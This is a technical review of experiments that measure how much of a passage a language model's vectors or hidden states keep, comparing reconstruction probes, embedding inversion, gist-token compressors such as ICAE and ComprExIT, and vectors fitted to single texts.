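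A decoder that outputs 512 tokens needs 512 inputs, but here it has only one vector. *Language Mixers IV*, a page on Badger's research site, explains that transformers do badly when every position receives a copy of that vector. Identical inputs produce identical keys and values, so attention can distinguish positions only by their positional signal. Badger and Neligeorge (2025), in *Know Your Limits*, found that transformer autoencoders trained far better when each position received a different part of the vector, a method they call unrolling.

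Suppose the vector has six numbers, the decoder has four positions and each position receives a window of four numbers. Position 1 gets numbers 1 to 4, position 2 gets 2 to 5, and position 3 gets 3 to 6. Position 4 wraps round to the start of the vector and gets 4, 5, 6 and 1. A learned linear projection, the same at every position, turns each window into a decoder input. In the experiments, the window was half as long as the vector.

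The decoder usually had the same size and architecture as the encoder. It learned to output all 512 tokens in one pass without seeing any earlier tokens, either the true ones or its own, so an early mistake can't cause later ones. But it also can't use one word to predict the next. If the vector makes "New York" and "Los Angeles" equally likely, the decoder has a loss of one bit on each word. A decoder that writes one word at a time has a loss of one bit on the first word and none on the second, because the first word determines the second.

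The encoder was not completely frozen in these tests. Badger replaced its table of token embeddings, which turns each input token into a vector, with a new one trained along with the decoder, because this reduced the control models' accuracy less. The frozen layers therefore received inputs that were not part of their original training. The scores measure what those layers can pass on after the inputs have adapted to them, not exactly what the original model kept.

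### The floor under the scores

| Encoder | Mixer: entropy ratio | Mixer: accuracy | Transformer: entropy ratio | Transformer: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.343 | 4.67% | 0.264 | 4.67% |
| Next-token prediction | 0.356 | 5.48% | 0.31 | 5.01% |
| Next-token prediction, then retrieval | 0.381 | 5.45% | 0.29 | 5.29% |
| Autoencoder, then retrieval | 0.375 | 5.46% | – | – |
| Autoencoder, new decoder | 0.952 | 76.96% | 0.624 | 33.5% |
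| Autoencoder, trained end to end | 0.968 | 91.84% | 0.698 | 43.3% |

The ratio of 0.624 does not match the loss Badger reports for the same run. That loss, 2.935 nats, gives a ratio of 0.675, which is also the figure in *Language Mixers IV*.

An encoder with random weights scores 0.343, almost as high as the next-token mixer's 0.356, so the mixer's score is not good evidence that it learned to keep about a third of the passage. Some of the random encoder's score comes from the decoder, which learns which tokens are common. Accuracy with an untrained encoder was 4.67 per cent for both architectures, as it would be if both decoders always output the most frequent token. The rest of the score may come from the vector, because a random network still produces different outputs for different texts. A run with a constant vector would have separated the two sources, but Badger does not report one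 for this test.

In the mixer, next-token training closes 2 per cent of the gap between the untrained model's loss and a perfect loss. It closes 6 per cent in the transformer, while training the mixer as an autoencoder closes 93 per cent. The 2 per cent from next-token training in the mixer is 0.12 nats per token, or about 90 bits over the whole passage, enough to identify seven tokens from a vocabulary of 8,000.

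Retrieval training, which teaches a model to give a query and its matching passage similar vectors, did little better. One mixer trained first as an autoencoder and then for retrieval ended with an entropy ratio of 0.375. Either the retrieval training removed most of the text from the vectors or left the text in a form the new decoder could not read.

The two autoencoder rows show how much the probe misses. The mixer autoencoder rebuilt 91.84 per cent of tokens with the decoder it had trained with, but only 76.96 per cent with a new decoder trained on the frozen encoder. The difference in loss is small (0.292 and 0.435 nats), and Badger concludes that the probe does not seriously underestimate what an autoencoder holds. This is fair for autoencoders, whose vectors developed alongside a decoder of the same kind. A next-token model's vectors weren't trained to suit such a decoder, so the control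 can't rule out that they hold text in a form the probe fails to read. The control is weaker still for transformers, since even the end-to-end transformer autoencoder got fewer than half the tokens right at this length, compared with 95.4 per cent at 256 tokens.

The mixer's vector has enough room for the passage, so its size does not explain the low scores. At 16 bits per number, it can hold about 16,000 bits, and 512 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary need about 6,600. Yet autoencoders that Badger trained on random tokens learned nothing, and autoencoders trained on web text did very badly on random tokens. The models trained on web text had learned a code that relies on the regularities of English to fit a passage into one vector.

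### Shorter passages and larger models

Badger then applied the probe to three published models, this time with their embedding tables frozen too. BERT large learned to fill in missing words, while the small Llama and Qwen models learned to predict the next word. The table gives the entropy ratio, with token accuracy in brackets.

| Passage length | BERT large | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Qwen 3, 0.6 billion parameters | BERT large, mathematical text |
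|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 0.719 (40.2%) | 0.665 (34.8%) | 0.614 (35.7%) | 0.891 (72.3%) |
| 64 tokens | 0.481 (11.6%) | 0.490 (11.2%) | 0.459 (12.7%) | 0.641 (26.8%) |
| 256 tokens | 0.406 (6.6%) | 0.434 (6.0%) | 0.414 (6.6%) | 0.528 (12.6%) |
| 512 tokens | 0.376 (6.0%) | 0.419 (5.3%) | 0.402 (5.6%) | 0.491 (9.6%) |

Llama and Qwen were trained with more than a thousand times as much compute as Badger's own transformers, but their accuracy at 512 tokens was almost the same. Their entropy ratios are higher, which Badger describes as a modest improvement. Part of the increase may come from their larger vocabularies, which raise the ratio for a given loss.

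These models have no untrained control. If the 4.67 per cent floor from the earlier test also holds here, then at each of the four lengths Qwen's vector yields about five more correct tokens than guessing would. BERT's yields between four and seven more, and Llama's between three and five. These figures are rough because the floor was measured with a different vocabulary, but they are consistent with a state that keeps a handful of tokens regardless of passage length. Those could be the last few tokens of the passage, but Badger does not report accuracy by position.

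BERT recovered roughly twice as many tokens from mathematical web pages. More predictable text needs fewer bits to rebuild, but it is also easier to guess. Without a baseline for guessing alone on this text, it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the vector.

Badger attributes the low scores to the training objective. Predicting one token usually requires only a few of the earlier ones. Training maps many passages to the same prediction and does not reward keeping enough information to recover the passage. This does a transformer little harm in ordinary use, because later tokens can still attend directly to the earlier ones, but it becomes a problem when the vector has to replace the text.

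The autoencoders support this account, since they show that similar networks can form much richer vectors under a different objective. The account explains why training need not preserve the text in a readable form, but it does not show that the text is gone. Other researchers have proved that different prompts almost always lead to different last-token states (discussed in a later section).

### Earlier inversions of embeddings and outputs

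Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, had already recovered short texts word for word from single embeddings, the vectors that search systems use to match texts by meaning. A decoder that generated the text in one attempt reproduced none of their 32-token passages exactly. They then embedded its output, compared the result with the target vector, and trained a second model to correct the text. After 50 rounds of correction, with a search over several candidates in each round, they recovered 92 per cent of the passages exactly. The vectors had not changed, so the one-attempt decoder had missed information they contained.

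Exact recovery fell with length in their results too. With an OpenAI embedding model, it dropped from 60.9 per cent for passages of about 32 tokens to 8 per cent for passages averaging 81. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied the same method to newer commercial embeddings, with only five rounds of correction and texts of 60 to 80 characters. They recovered 47.4 per cent of health-related instructions and 24.5 per cent of general ones exactly from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. They suggest that repetitive phrasing may have made the health-related instructions easier to recover. Exact recovery was lowest for short pieces of code.

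In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) reconstructed prompts from the probabilities that Llama-2 7B gave to every possible next token. They split the list of probabilities into pieces that a pretrained decoder could take as input. The decoder exactly recovered 27 per cent of prompts of up to 64 tokens, and 10.5 per cent of code prompts from another collection.

The model computes its next-token probabilities from the last token's final state with one matrix and a normalisation step. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) showed in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* how to reverse this and recover the state up to a linear transformation. From that single state they also recovered 27 per cent of prompts exactly. Badger used the same kind of state but recovered only 11.2 per cent of individual tokens from 64-token web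 passages with Llama.

Badger attributes the contrast to shorter and less varied prompts, and he found that both make recovery easier. The decoders also differ, because Nazir and colleagues used a pretrained model that generates one token at a time, which helps it turn partial information into a well-formed instruction. Their single-state method recovered only 4.1 per cent of prompts from a dataset of human conversations not used in its training.

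Reconstruction was much better when it also used states from later steps of the model's answer. For the chat version of Llama 2, exact recovery rose from 24.3 per cent with one state to 51.1 per cent with 64. The model can still attend to the prompt as it writes, so its later states can contain parts of the prompt that could not be recovered from the first. A poor reconstruction from the prompt's last token therefore doesn't reliably show how much information is available to the model as a whole.

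### Rep2Text and the effect of the decoder

In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) reach a more optimistic conclusion than Badger. They report recovering roughly half the tokens of a 16-token passage from a single last-token state.

Their decoder is an ordinary pretrained language model with frozen weights. They train only an adapter, a small two-layer network that turns the state into a series of vectors like those the decoder normally receives for words, with 16 vectors for a 16-token passage. They train it on 640,000 Wikipedia passages with teacher forcing, which gives the decoder the correct preceding tokens. At test time, the decoder continues from its own output. They use a separate adapter for each passage length and layer they study.

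| Passage length | Badger, Llama: tokens right and in place | Zhao and colleagues, Llama: ROUGE-1 | Zhao and colleagues, Llama: ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 34.8% | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| 64 tokens | 11.2% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 256 tokens | 6.0% | 0.30 | 0.07 |

Zhao and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for the two shorter lengths and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for 256 tokens. The smaller model scored 0.46 at 16 tokens, so model size probably matters little here.

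ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two texts share, wherever they occur, and ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of neighbouring words. A rebuilt passage that is shifted by one word can have a high ROUGE-1 score and a token accuracy near zero. Long passages also share many common words whatever their subject, which probably explains much of why the gap widens with length. A ROUGE-2 of 0.07 at 256 tokens suggests that little of the original phrasing is left.

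A second difference is the decoder's knowledge of language. To test how much this knowledge could contribute alone, Zhao and colleagues trained an adapter on states paired with unrelated passages. ROUGE-L, which scores the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, fell from 0.474 to 0.076, so most of the score depended on having the correct state. When they trained the system to output the passage with its words reversed, the score was still 0.410, even though a language model's knowledge of English helps little with reversed text. Both tests used 16-token passages, and there is no matching control at 256 tokens, where chance overlap should be greater.

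The decoder's size made little difference. For states from Mistral-7B, a 3-billion-parameter Llama decoder scored 0.52 on ROUGE-1, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen decoder scored 0.51. Fine-tuning the decoder as well as the adapter raised ROUGE-1 by only 0.03. If these decoders' advantage over Badger's is not just a result of the scoring, it more likely comes from pretraining and from writing one token at a time than from size.

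Badger always probes the final layer, while Zhao and colleagues mostly use layer 10. In the eight-billion-parameter Llama, ROUGE-1 was 0.48 at layers 10 and 15 and fell to 0.40 by layer 30 of 32. Mistral peaked at 0.55 in layer 15 and then fell to 0.47. Both declines are consistent with the last layers discarding detail as they predict the next token, but Gemma-7B's score rose from 0.45 at layer 4 to 0.64 at layer 26 of 28, the best result for any model. Probing near the output may therefore reduce Badger's accuracy with Llama, but it does not do so in every model.

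Rep2Text probably also benefits from its choice of text, since encyclopedia articles follow more regular patterns than general web pages. Its errors show it relying on those patterns. From one state it rebuilt the opening of a list of foreign-language films submitted to the 37th Academy Awards, but wrote "80th" instead of "37th" and gave the number of films as 14 instead of 18. A passage about people called Rob James came back as a similar page about Mark Jones. The kind of page is easier to recover than the names and numbers on it, so Rep2Text would do poorly on a tracking number.

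Zhao and colleagues retrained the embedding-inversion method on Mistral's last-token states with 32-token passages. Repeated correction had worked well on search embeddings, but here 50 rounds left ROUGE-1 unchanged at 0.38. The researchers suggest that these states give the correcting model a less useful signal about how to improve its guess.

### Rich vectors that a decoder did not read

The experiments so far measure what a new decoder can extract from a vector. Badger also tested whether a language model can learn to use such vectors in place of text. In his memory models, an encoder turns each chunk of 256 tokens into one vector, and a decoder reads the vectors of earlier chunks along with the tokens of the current one.

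He tested them on two copying tasks. In the copy task, a 512-token passage appears twice, and the model has to predict the second appearance. It is given the correct earlier tokens of the repeat, so the vectors need to supply only what those tokens don't reveal about the next one. Without using the vectors, a model predicts about 42 per cent of tokens correctly. In the blank copy task, the tokens of the repeat are hidden, so the vectors must hold enough information to reconstruct the whole passage. A model that gets nothing from the vectors scores close to zero.

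Memory models trained only on next-token prediction failed both. One predicted 43.15 per cent of tokens in ordinary text and 43.65 per cent in the copy task, so having the passage in its memory barely improved its predictions. When Badger trained the same design on copying as well, copy accuracy rose to 86.1 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary text fell by only about one point.

In the more revealing test, Badger took the encoder from a trained autoencoder, froze it, and trained a new decoder on the copy task. A suitable decoder can rebuild most of a passage from vectors of this kind, but they didn't help the new decoder. He suspected that guessing from the preceding words was so much easier to learn that the decoder never learned to use the vectors.

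So he trained the decoder first on blank copy, where it had no preceding words to rely on, and then on ordinary copying. Its copy accuracy rose well above chance. In the runs that combined copying with next-token prediction, the model with a frozen encoder copied 82.7 per cent of tokens. On blank copy it reached 52.6 per cent, slightly more than the 50.6 per cent of a model whose encoder was also trained.

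The same preparation did not work with frozen encoders trained only on next-token prediction, because the decoder could not learn blank copy from their vectors. The autoencoder's vectors contained the content, and the decoder had to learn to read it, but with the same training it recovered little from the next-token encoders' vectors.

The result also matters for probing decoders trained with teacher forcing. They too can predict each token from the earlier ones instead of reading the vectors, so a poor score may show only that the decoder relied on those tokens. Badger's reconstruction probe avoids this problem because it never sees earlier tokens. A teacher-forced probe, such as the one Ye and colleagues later used on gist tokens, could guard against it by starting training with the text hidden.

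A decoder does not always need such a stage. *Language Mixers IV* describes another experiment, in which a mixer decoder received a frozen autoencoder's vector for the entire passage, including the words it had yet to predict. Its next-token loss fell substantially without special preparation, though not to near zero. Doubling the number of decoder layers made no significant difference, so a lack of capacity probably did not explain the remaining loss.

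The match between encoder and decoder also matters. When Badger gave a transformer decoder frozen vectors from a mixer encoder, the decoder trained less efficiently than one with no memory. He also taught a pretrained one-billion-parameter Llama model to use memory vectors. It learned to copy, but after 32,000 training steps its score on MMLU, a broad test of factual knowledge, had fallen from 37.8 to 28.7 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

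## Tracing the loss through the compressor's layers and slots

Badger's probe produces one score for the whole encoder, so it doesn't show where inside the encoder the text is lost. Ye and colleagues tried to narrow this down. They argue that in compressors built from language models, the gist tokens gather content from the same parts of the text and neglect others, and later layers dilute what earlier layers have gathered. To correct both structural faults, they built a compressor called ComprExIT, named after the paper's original title, *Context Compression via Explicit Information Transmission*.

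### Gist tokens that attend to the same places

For the first diagnosis, Ye and colleagues ran ICAE on 1,000 passages from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They took the gist tokens' attention weights in the compressor's last layer and averaged them over the layer's attention heads, which compute attention in parallel. This gave a table in which each row shows how much weight one gist token puts on each token of the passage. Gist tokens that cover different parts of the passage should have rows with little correlation, but ICAE's rows tended to be correlated.

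The researchers also computed the table's singular values, σ, which indicate how many independent patterns the rows contain. They summarise them as an effective rank:

$$\text{erank}(A) = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \tilde\sigma_i \log \tilde\sigma_i\Big), \qquad \tilde\sigma_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Four gist tokens have an effective rank of 4 if their singular values are equal, but only 2.6 if one value makes up 70 per cent of the total and the others 10 per cent each. ICAE's singular values fell quickly, so a few patterns accounted for most of its attention. In one example, most gist tokens attended to "Broncos" and not to the name "Marcus".

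This evidence is weaker than it looks. Gist tokens take in content at every layer, but the measurement covers only the last. Averaging over heads can also hide differences. Suppose one gist token attends to "Paris" with its first head and to "2012" with its second, while another does the reverse. Their averaged attention rows are identical, but the two heads extract different features, so the gist tokens hold different content. SQuAD is also an odd choice for measuring wasted capacity. Its passages average 137 tokens and ICAE always uses 128 gist tokens, so there was nearly one gist token per text token and little need to divide the content among them.

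*Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting* (Petrov, Sandler and colleagues, 2025) provides better support. It reports that ordinary gist tokens did badly on passages of a few hundred tokens even at a compression ratio of 1, where the model only has to copy. Averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens worked better. At a ratio of 2, a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model using gist tokens gave wrong answers to 60.6 per cent of questions from DROP, a reading test that requires some arithmetic. With averaging, it got 29.6 per cent wrong. A model that never saw the passage got 65.6 per cent wrong.

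They then tested whether one transformer layer alone could learn to make each gist token output the average of its own window of text. When text length varied and the gist tokens could attend anywhere, the layer did not learn the task, and its attention spread over the whole text. When a mask confined each gist token to its own window, the layer was nearly perfect. Petrov and colleagues also prove that attention with bounded weights cannot single out one position in an arbitrarily long text, because the signals that mark the positions become too similar. So gist tokens do have trouble covering separate parts of a text, at least when the design doesn't assign a part to each token.

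Gist tokens don't necessarily have to coordinate, however. Feldman and Artzi (2025), in *No Mean Feat*, compared three compressors on six reading tests. In the standard design, each gist token sees only the gist tokens before it. Letting them all see one another raised the F1 score at ratio 4 from 50.9 to 62.0 for Qwen3-1.7B, but only from 56.3 to 57.9 for Llama-3.2-1B. Mean pooling, which averages each run of four neighbouring states, scored 66.4 and 62.8. Its slots (the vectors of the compressed representation) don't coordinate, since each is assigned its own four tokens regardless of content. Mean pooling also has the advantage of an encoder that lets every text token attend in both directions. At a ratio of 128, gist tokens that could see one another matched or beat mean pooling in several settings.

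### A peak in the middle layers

For the second diagnosis, Ye and colleagues tested each layer of the language model separately. They averaged neighbouring states from the layer into compressed vectors and trained a separate readout for it. The middle layers were the most useful and the last layer was the least. They concluded that repeated processing dilutes the content, as later layers shift towards predicting the next token.

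Their argument is about gist tokens, but this probe uses the states of ordinary text tokens. An ordinary token's last state is used to predict the next token, while ICAE trains a gist token so that its last state is useful to the reader. A decline in the states of ordinary tokens is therefore poor evidence of a decline in those of gist tokens.

Ye and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. Let p₀ to p_L be the distributions of the gist tokens' states from the input to the last layer, and p_dec the distribution that the reader expects. With 𝒲 as the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become another,

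$$\mathcal{W}(p_L, p_{\text{dec}}) \le \mathcal{W}(p_0, p_{\text{dec}}) + \sum_{\ell=0}^{L-1} \mathcal{W}(p_{\ell+1}, p_\ell)$$

They infer that small shifts at each layer can add up to a large mismatch. This is possible, but the inequality doesn't show that it happens, because it holds for any sequence of shifts, including ones that cancel out or lead straight to vectors that suit the reader. A mismatch also isn't the same as a loss of information, since a suitable decoder might read the shifted vectors perfectly well.

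### Mixing the layers and assigning the slots

ComprExIT leaves the language model's weights unchanged and adds about 1 per cent more parameters. It works in four steps.

1. The language model processes the text once, and ComprExIT keeps the state of every token at every layer.
2. For each token, it mixes the states from all layers into one vector, called a token anchor.
3. It decides how much of each anchor goes into each slot.
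4. It adds up the contributions to each slot, and a small network converts the totals into input for the reader.

In the second step, the anchor for token t is a weighted sum of that token's states:

$$\tilde h_t = \sum_{\ell} \alpha_{t,\ell}\, W_a h_t^{(\ell)}$$

W_a is a learned matrix, and the weights α sum to 1. To set the weights for a token, ComprExIT averages the token's states over all layers, using learned proportions, and then compares this average with the state at each layer. The weights therefore differ from token to token, so a number and a comma can draw on different layers.

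The third step uses optimal transport, a method for moving goods from senders to receivers at the lowest total cost. The senders are the anchors and the receivers are the slots. At a compression ratio of 4, each slot starts with a field of four neighbouring tokens, and the average of their anchors serves as its description. The cost of sending anchor t to slot k is 1 − U, where U is the cosine similarity of the anchor and the description after a learned projection. ComprExIT then looks for the plan Π that solves

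$$\min_{\Pi \ge 0} \sum_{t,k} \Pi_{t,k}\,(1 - U_{t,k}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k \Pi_{t,k} = \rho_t, \quad \sum_t \Pi_{t,k} = \frac{1}{K}$$

The first constraint gives each token a capacity ρ, which the system learns to make larger for important tokens. The second gives each of the K slots an equal share of the total capacity.

Suppose the text is "The code is 7319", with one token per word, two slots and a field of two tokens for each. The capacities are 0.1 for "The", 0.2 for "code", 0.1 for "is" and 0.6 for "7319". Each slot has to receive 0.5, but the first field supplies only 0.3 and the second supplies 0.7. The plan must move 0.2 from the second field to the first slot. Since "is" has only 0.1 to give, at least half of that has to come from the number, which ends up in both slots. (A probe that reads one slot at a time, as Deng and colleagues' did with gist tokens, could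 miss part of such a number.)

ComprExIT finds an approximate solution with the Sinkhorn algorithm, which alternately rescales the rows and columns of the plan to bring their totals closer to the constraints. It does this 30 times, within segments of 128 tokens. Storing the states of all layers takes memory. On a 32,000-token text, ComprExIT's peak use was 32.6 gigabytes, compared with 23.4 for ICAE.

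### What each part contributes

Ye and colleagues trained ComprExIT and competing methods first on next-token prediction and then on question answering, without showing the compressor the questions. At a compression ratio of 4 with Llama-3.2-1B, ComprExIT reached an average F1 of 66.55, compared with 56.16 for ICAE. The same language model scored 66.72 when given the full text and a few learned prompt vectors.

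Despite its average score, ComprExIT is weak on exact wording. On SQuAD, its answers exactly matched the reference 51.4 per cent of the time, against 71.9 per cent with the full text. It made up the difference on other datasets, where it outscored the full-text model. That model had less to train, so its score isn't a true upper limit. On six datasets outside the training data, ComprExIT fell behind the full text again, with an average F1 score of 51.0 against 59.4. ICAE averaged 38.9.

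The researchers then removed or replaced parts of the method and retrained it:

| Version, Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers) | Average F1 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Full ComprExIT | 66.55 | – |
| Window attention instead of optimal transport | 61.94 | −4.61 |
| Embedding layer only | 44.49 | −22.06 |
| Layer 5 only | 61.39 | −5.16 |
| Layer 9 only | 63.89 | −2.66 |
| Layer 14 only | 60.74 | −5.81 |
| Last layer only | 49.35 | −17.20 |

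Window attention keeps each slot close to its own part of the text but removes the joint plan. Switching to it lowered the score by 4.61 points. This is better evidence for coordinated assignment than the attention maps are, because it comes from changing the method. Varying the number of Sinkhorn rounds also supports coordinated assignment. The score was 61.32 with five rounds, which leave the plan only roughly balanced. It rose to 65.49 with ten rounds and levelled off at about 30 rounds. Some of the benefit may come from optimal transport's ability to bring in content from further away. Halving the segment length to 64 tokens, which limits that distance, lowered the score by 2.5 points.

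Even without coordination, ComprExIT beat ICAE by almost six points, more than half of its full lead. This part of the lead must come from something else, such as the fixed fields, the mixing of layers, or leaving the language model's weights unchanged.

Ye and colleagues also compared ICAE's attention with ComprExIT's transport plan and found much less overlap between slots in the plan. ComprExIT's design accounts for part of this difference, because every slot starts from a different field and receives an equal share. The plan also describes only the last stage of compression. By then, a language model has already mixed content between tokens, so two slots with separate sources may still hold some of the same content.

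A similar problem affects their count of important entities. For each slot, they listed the three named entities with the most weight, then counted how many of a passage's ten most relevant entities appeared on any list. ComprExIT covered nearly all of them on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from two paragraphs. But those passages average 232 tokens, which gives ComprExIT about 58 slots spread evenly over the text. Its lists therefore have 174 places, so few entities could be left out. ICAE missed some even with 128 gist tokens, so the count does reflect a real difference in where the two methods place weight, but it doesn't measure what information they keep.

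### Why the embeddings come last

The scores for single layers peak at layer 9 and drop steeply at the end, but they don't show how much information each layer holds. The embedding layer has the lowest score in the table, even though no later layer can hold more information about the text. Every token in the vocabulary has its own embedding, so anyone with the embedding table can look up each vector and recover the text perfectly.

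ComprExIT does lose some of the text's word order when it combines the embeddings into slots. Llama's embeddings contain no information about position, and nothing in the equations above depends on a token's place within its field, so the slots are the same whatever the order of the four tokens in a field. In later layers, each token's state already reflects its position and the words before it, so more of the order survives. The curve therefore depends on how well each layer's states survive being added together and how well a small network and a frozen reader can use the result, so it doesn't measure how much information each layer contains.

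The same goes for the last layer. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried to recover ten-token prompts from GPT-2's last-layer states, one for each token. They searched position by position for the token that would reproduce the state when run through the model. They recovered 66.9 per cent of prompts exactly with their standard settings, and 97.5 per cent with a longer search over more candidates. The result doesn't transfer directly to ComprExIT, because GPT-2 is a small model and the study didn't merge its states into slots. But it does show that a model's last layer can determine the text almost completely, even though that layer is used to predict the next token.

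Feldman and Artzi's results suggest that the ranking of the layers depends on which parts of the system can learn. They ran their mean-pooling compressor on Gemma 2 with two billion parameters at ratio 4:

| What the reader receives | Encoder | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged last-layer states | trained | 68.1 |
| Averaged last-layer states | frozen | 57.4 |
| Averaged token embeddings | none | 58.7 |

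Here the embeddings did slightly better than the frozen last layer, the reverse of what Ye and colleagues found. One difference is that Feldman and Artzi trained their reader, while ComprExIT's stays frozen, and a trained reader may be able to do the contextual processing that raw embeddings lack. The frozen encoder may also have been at a disadvantage because the method removes the mask that stops tokens from attending to later ones. If the frozen version also ran without that mask, it was processing text in a way it hadn't been trained to.

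Training the encoder raised the last layer's score by almost eleven points. With Llama-3.2-1B, the trained version scored 62.8, only three points below the model with the full text. The last layer is a good source of compressed vectors once it has learned to compress, rather than only to predict the next token. ICAE's last layer has learned to compress, so the low score of ComprExIT's last-layer version doesn't explain ICAE's problems.

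Ye and colleagues' account of the later layers has a precedent in work by Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019). Their paper, *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, estimated how much information a token's state carries about that token at each layer. They trained transformers of the same design for three tasks: predicting the next word, translating, and filling in hidden words. For the 1,000 most frequent tokens, they sorted five million states per layer into 10,000 clusters and calculated the mutual information between cluster and token.

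In the next-word model, this information fell from layer to layer. It fell much less in the translation model, whose later stages still need the word. In the model that filled in hidden words, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers, presumably because that model outputs the current word, not the next one. Voita and colleagues concluded that a next-word model gradually loses information about the past as it forms predictions about the future.

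The two sets of results agree only from the middle layers onwards. Voita and colleagues' measure is highest at the bottom of the network, where ComprExIT scores lowest. This is probably because answering questions requires knowing what each word refers to and how it relates to its neighbours, as well as which word it is, and the model works out those relationships and references over the first several layers. The clusters are also coarse. Two states can fall in the same cluster and still differ in a way that reveals their tokens, so a drop in the estimate may mean that a token's identity has become less prominent, not that it has been lost.

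The best layer also varies with the kind of content. Zhao and colleagues' decoder, tested on the eight-billion-parameter Llama, recovered sentence structure best from layer 10 and named entities best from layer 15. ComprExIT's weights show a similar pattern. Names, nouns, adjectives and numbers draw more on the middle layers, while other tokens draw more on the first few. Most of the weight falls before layer 10, so the early layers are useful in a mixture even though the embeddings do badly alone. The mixture beats the best single layer by 2.66 points.

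### The check with an independent decoder

Ye and colleagues checked whether ComprExIT's vectors merely suited its reader. They ran the reconstruction test from the first section, training a new 158-million-parameter decoder on each compressor's vectors.

| Compressor | NLL, nats per token | Equally likely choices per token | Entropy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAE | 4.294 | 73 | 0.635 |
| 500xCompressor | 4.176 | 65 | 0.645 |
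| ComprExIT | 0.639 | 1.9 | 0.946 |

The third column is the exponential of the NLL. The difference between ICAE and ComprExIT is 3.655 nats per token, or about 2,700 bits over a 512-token text. Both decoders had the same size, training and access to earlier tokens, so knowledge of the language can't account for the difference. ComprExIT's vectors gave its decoder far more information about the text.

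The entropy ratios of ICAE (0.635), 500xCompressor (0.645) and ComprExIT (about 0.95) can't be read as the share of the text each one kept, because the uniform baseline is too weak, as the first section explained. Badger's memory models indicate how high a decoder can score without help from any vectors. Those trained only to predict the next token made almost no use of their memory vectors, yet their entropy ratios were about 0.68, higher than those of ICAE and 500xCompressor.

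Badger's figure can't simply serve as the baseline for Ye and colleagues' experiment. His vocabulary has about 8,000 tokens and theirs has 128,256, so an entropy ratio of 0.68 corresponds to 2.89 nats per token for him and 3.76 for them. Larger vocabularies also have longer tokens, which are harder to guess. The experiments differ in their models, training and text too (educational web pages versus passages from question-answering datasets). The comparison establishes only that a score of 0.635 is within the range that knowledge of the language alone can produce.

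The score for 500xCompressor adds to the suspicion. Its reader receives the gist tokens' keys and values from every layer, but Ye and colleagues probed the gist tokens' final output states so as to treat all methods alike. A transformer computes each layer's keys and values from that layer's input, so nothing the reader receives depends on the final outputs, and training never shaped those outputs to carry the text. They still scored slightly better than the vectors ICAE trains for its reader, which would make sense if the decoder were getting little from either.

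ICAE's vectors do carry information about the passage. On SQuAD, the three-billion-parameter version reached an F1 of 62.5, while the untrained language model without the passage scored 17.2. Storing a few facts per passage would be enough to reach that score and would hardly change an NLL averaged over 512 tokens. The decoder may also have relied on the earlier tokens and never learned to use the vectors, as happened in Badger's copying experiment. ComprExIT's vectors are easier to learn from because they follow the order of the text and each draws mainly on its own few tokens.

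A text-only control would show how much the decoder got from ICAE. The researchers would train the same decoder on the same passages for the same 10,000 steps, again with the correct earlier tokens in view, but replace the compressed vectors with a constant. Badger used this kind of control for his memory models, replacing the memory vectors with vectors of ones. If the control also reached about 4.3 nats per token, the decoder would have gained nothing from ICAE's vectors. If it reached 5.5, the vectors would have contributed 1.2 nats per token, or about 890 bits per passage. ComprExIT's result doesn't depend on this control, because a small decoder with so little training could not plausibly reach 0.64 nats per token on ordinary prose from the earlier tokens alone.

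The same decoder could test the claim about layers. Ye and colleagues give only question-answering scores for the single-layer versions of ComprExIT. If the decoder rebuilt the text well from the embedding-layer version and badly from the last-layer version, the two low scores would have different causes. The embedding-layer version would have kept the words in a form that the reader couldn't use, while the last-layer version would have lost them or kept them in a form that neither the reader nor the decoder could use.

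## How much text one vector can hold when it is fitted to that text

A trained compressor might lose text because its vectors are too small. To find out how much text a vector can hold, Kuratov and colleagues searched directly for an input vector that makes a frozen language model reproduce one particular text, instead of using a compressor. With Llama-3.1-8B, a single vector was enough to reproduce 1,568 tokens. Later experiments showed that a model can reproduce a text from such a vector but be unable to do much else with it.

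### Fitting a vector to one text

The search for each text starts with a new vector of random numbers, as wide as the model's token embeddings, placed in front of the text. The model, whose weights stay fixed, predicts each token from the vector and the correct earlier tokens. An optimiser then adjusts the vector slightly to lower the NLL. These two steps repeat until the model's top choice is correct at every position, up to a limit of 5,000 times. Fitting one text took between a dozen seconds and 20 minutes on an A100 graphics processor. *Memory Tokens* (2025) describes the same procedure and treats the vector as the embedding of a new word in the model's vocabulary.

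A simple count gives an upper limit on the length of the text. A vector of d numbers with b bits each has room for d × b bits, and picking one token from a vocabulary V takes log₂|V| bits, so the number of tokens L satisfies

$$L \le \frac{d \times b}{\log_2 |V|}$$

The vector for Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 16-bit numbers, or 32,768 bits, which is enough to specify about 1,931 tokens. The vector for Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits, enough for about 3,860 tokens. These limits apply when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. Ordinary prose is much more predictable, so a vector that supplied only what the model can't predict could in principle cover a longer text.

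Kuratov and colleagues fitted vectors to 50 texts at each of several lengths, and counted a length as successful if teacher-forced accuracy exceeded 99 per cent. The table gives the longest successful length and the average information gain.

| Frozen model | Numbers in the vector | Books: tokens | Books: bits gained | Random words: tokens | Random words: bits gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 160 | 793 | 139 | 1,108 |
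| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 512 | 2,120 | 316 | 2,265 |
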